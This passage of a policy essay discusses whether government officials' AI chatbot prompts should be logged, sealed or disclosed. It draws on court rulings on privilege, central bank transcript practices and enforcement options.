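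Rakoff rejected the claim because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, including government authorities. The defendant's lawyers also hadn't asked him to use Claude, so the conversations didn't count as work they had commissioned. Rakoff added that if the defendant had typed in confidential advice from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege over it. An American official who pastes a government lawyer's memo into a public chatbot could face the same argument.

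Other courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that a woman representing herself hadn't given up protection for her case preparations by using AI, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons", according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. Courts have also protected lawyers' own prompts (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Spencer Fane, another law firm, thinks that a business account with a confidentiality clause gives a user a stronger claim to protection than a consumer account on default settings.

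These rulings concern lawsuits, not requests under disclosure laws, but they show that a conversation with a personal chatbot, unlike one in a corridor, may remain on a company's servers. A court can obtain it even though the department's own investigators can't.

### Who should be able to read the log, and when

A department could deposit the log's hash with the national archive, seal the log and release it years later. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that a five-year delay is too short to stop records from affecting candour, because members still changed how they spoke. A longer delay protects candour better, but the public learns about mistakes too late to correct them. A court hearing a case about the stockpile after two years needs the log immediately, and every exception for courts makes advisers trust the seal less.

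Officials also have reason to doubt that a seal will last. The Federal Reserve published transcripts of meetings whose participants had believed that nobody would ever read them. A law that fixes the release date is more convincing than a minister's promise, though a later parliament can change the law.

Another option is to open the log only to auditors and official inquiries. The evidence on accountability also supports this choice, since a minister can't easily predict these readers' views. An audit office could publish how often ministers overruled good advice without publishing any prompts, but the public would have to trust the auditor. The log would also need an exemption from disclosure law, and a government could stretch it to cover documents that have little to do with candour.

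A department could instead give officials a private drafting space and start the record only when somebody relies on the output. The US National Archives' guidance comes close to this by letting staff discard AI material used for "personal convenience", in the words of FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. Such a rule would have protected Official A's first prompt, but the department would have lost the half-release draft. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that create no record of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight.

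Lawyers face a similar problem. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Minerva26, December 2026) reported on a case in which an expert witness's team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she would read. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinions, but no complete record of them existed. Choosing what an expert reads can look like mere preparation at the time, as did the search that left out the laboratory bulletin.

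The department can decide what to log by tool, instead of asking officials to judge what they relied on. It could offer a private chatbot with no access to departmental files, where anyone can ask what an antiviral does or why a forecast might be wrong. A second tool would search the files, draft briefings and log everything. Someone could still copy text from the private chatbot into a briefing, but the log would record every search of the files, and the department could require staff to label copied text.

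The Bank of England divides its interest-rate meetings in a similar way, following a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh. It publishes a transcript of the final policy meeting after eight years, but not of the earlier discussions. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Meade, who studied dissent at the Federal Reserve, expects Warsh to seek more open debate at Fed meetings too.

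Penalties for using unofficial channels are the hardest of these measures to enforce. If officials have a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than 20 times what they gain by going off the record to deter them, and automatic deletion lowers that chance further. Heavy penalties may also lead people who have already used a personal account to hide it instead of forwarding the messages. Penalties make more sense for switching on automatic deletion or refusing to hand over messages, which are easier to prove than forgetting to record a prompt. For staff who use their phones out of convenience, a good official tool will probably work better than the threat of a penalty.

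A department can test which problem it has by introducing the log in half its teams, chosen at random. If logged prompts fall by a third in those teams while visits to public chatbots from their office computers rise by about the same number, the questions have probably moved elsewhere. If visits don't rise, officials may be asking fewer questions or may have switched to their phones, so the department should also survey them anonymously.
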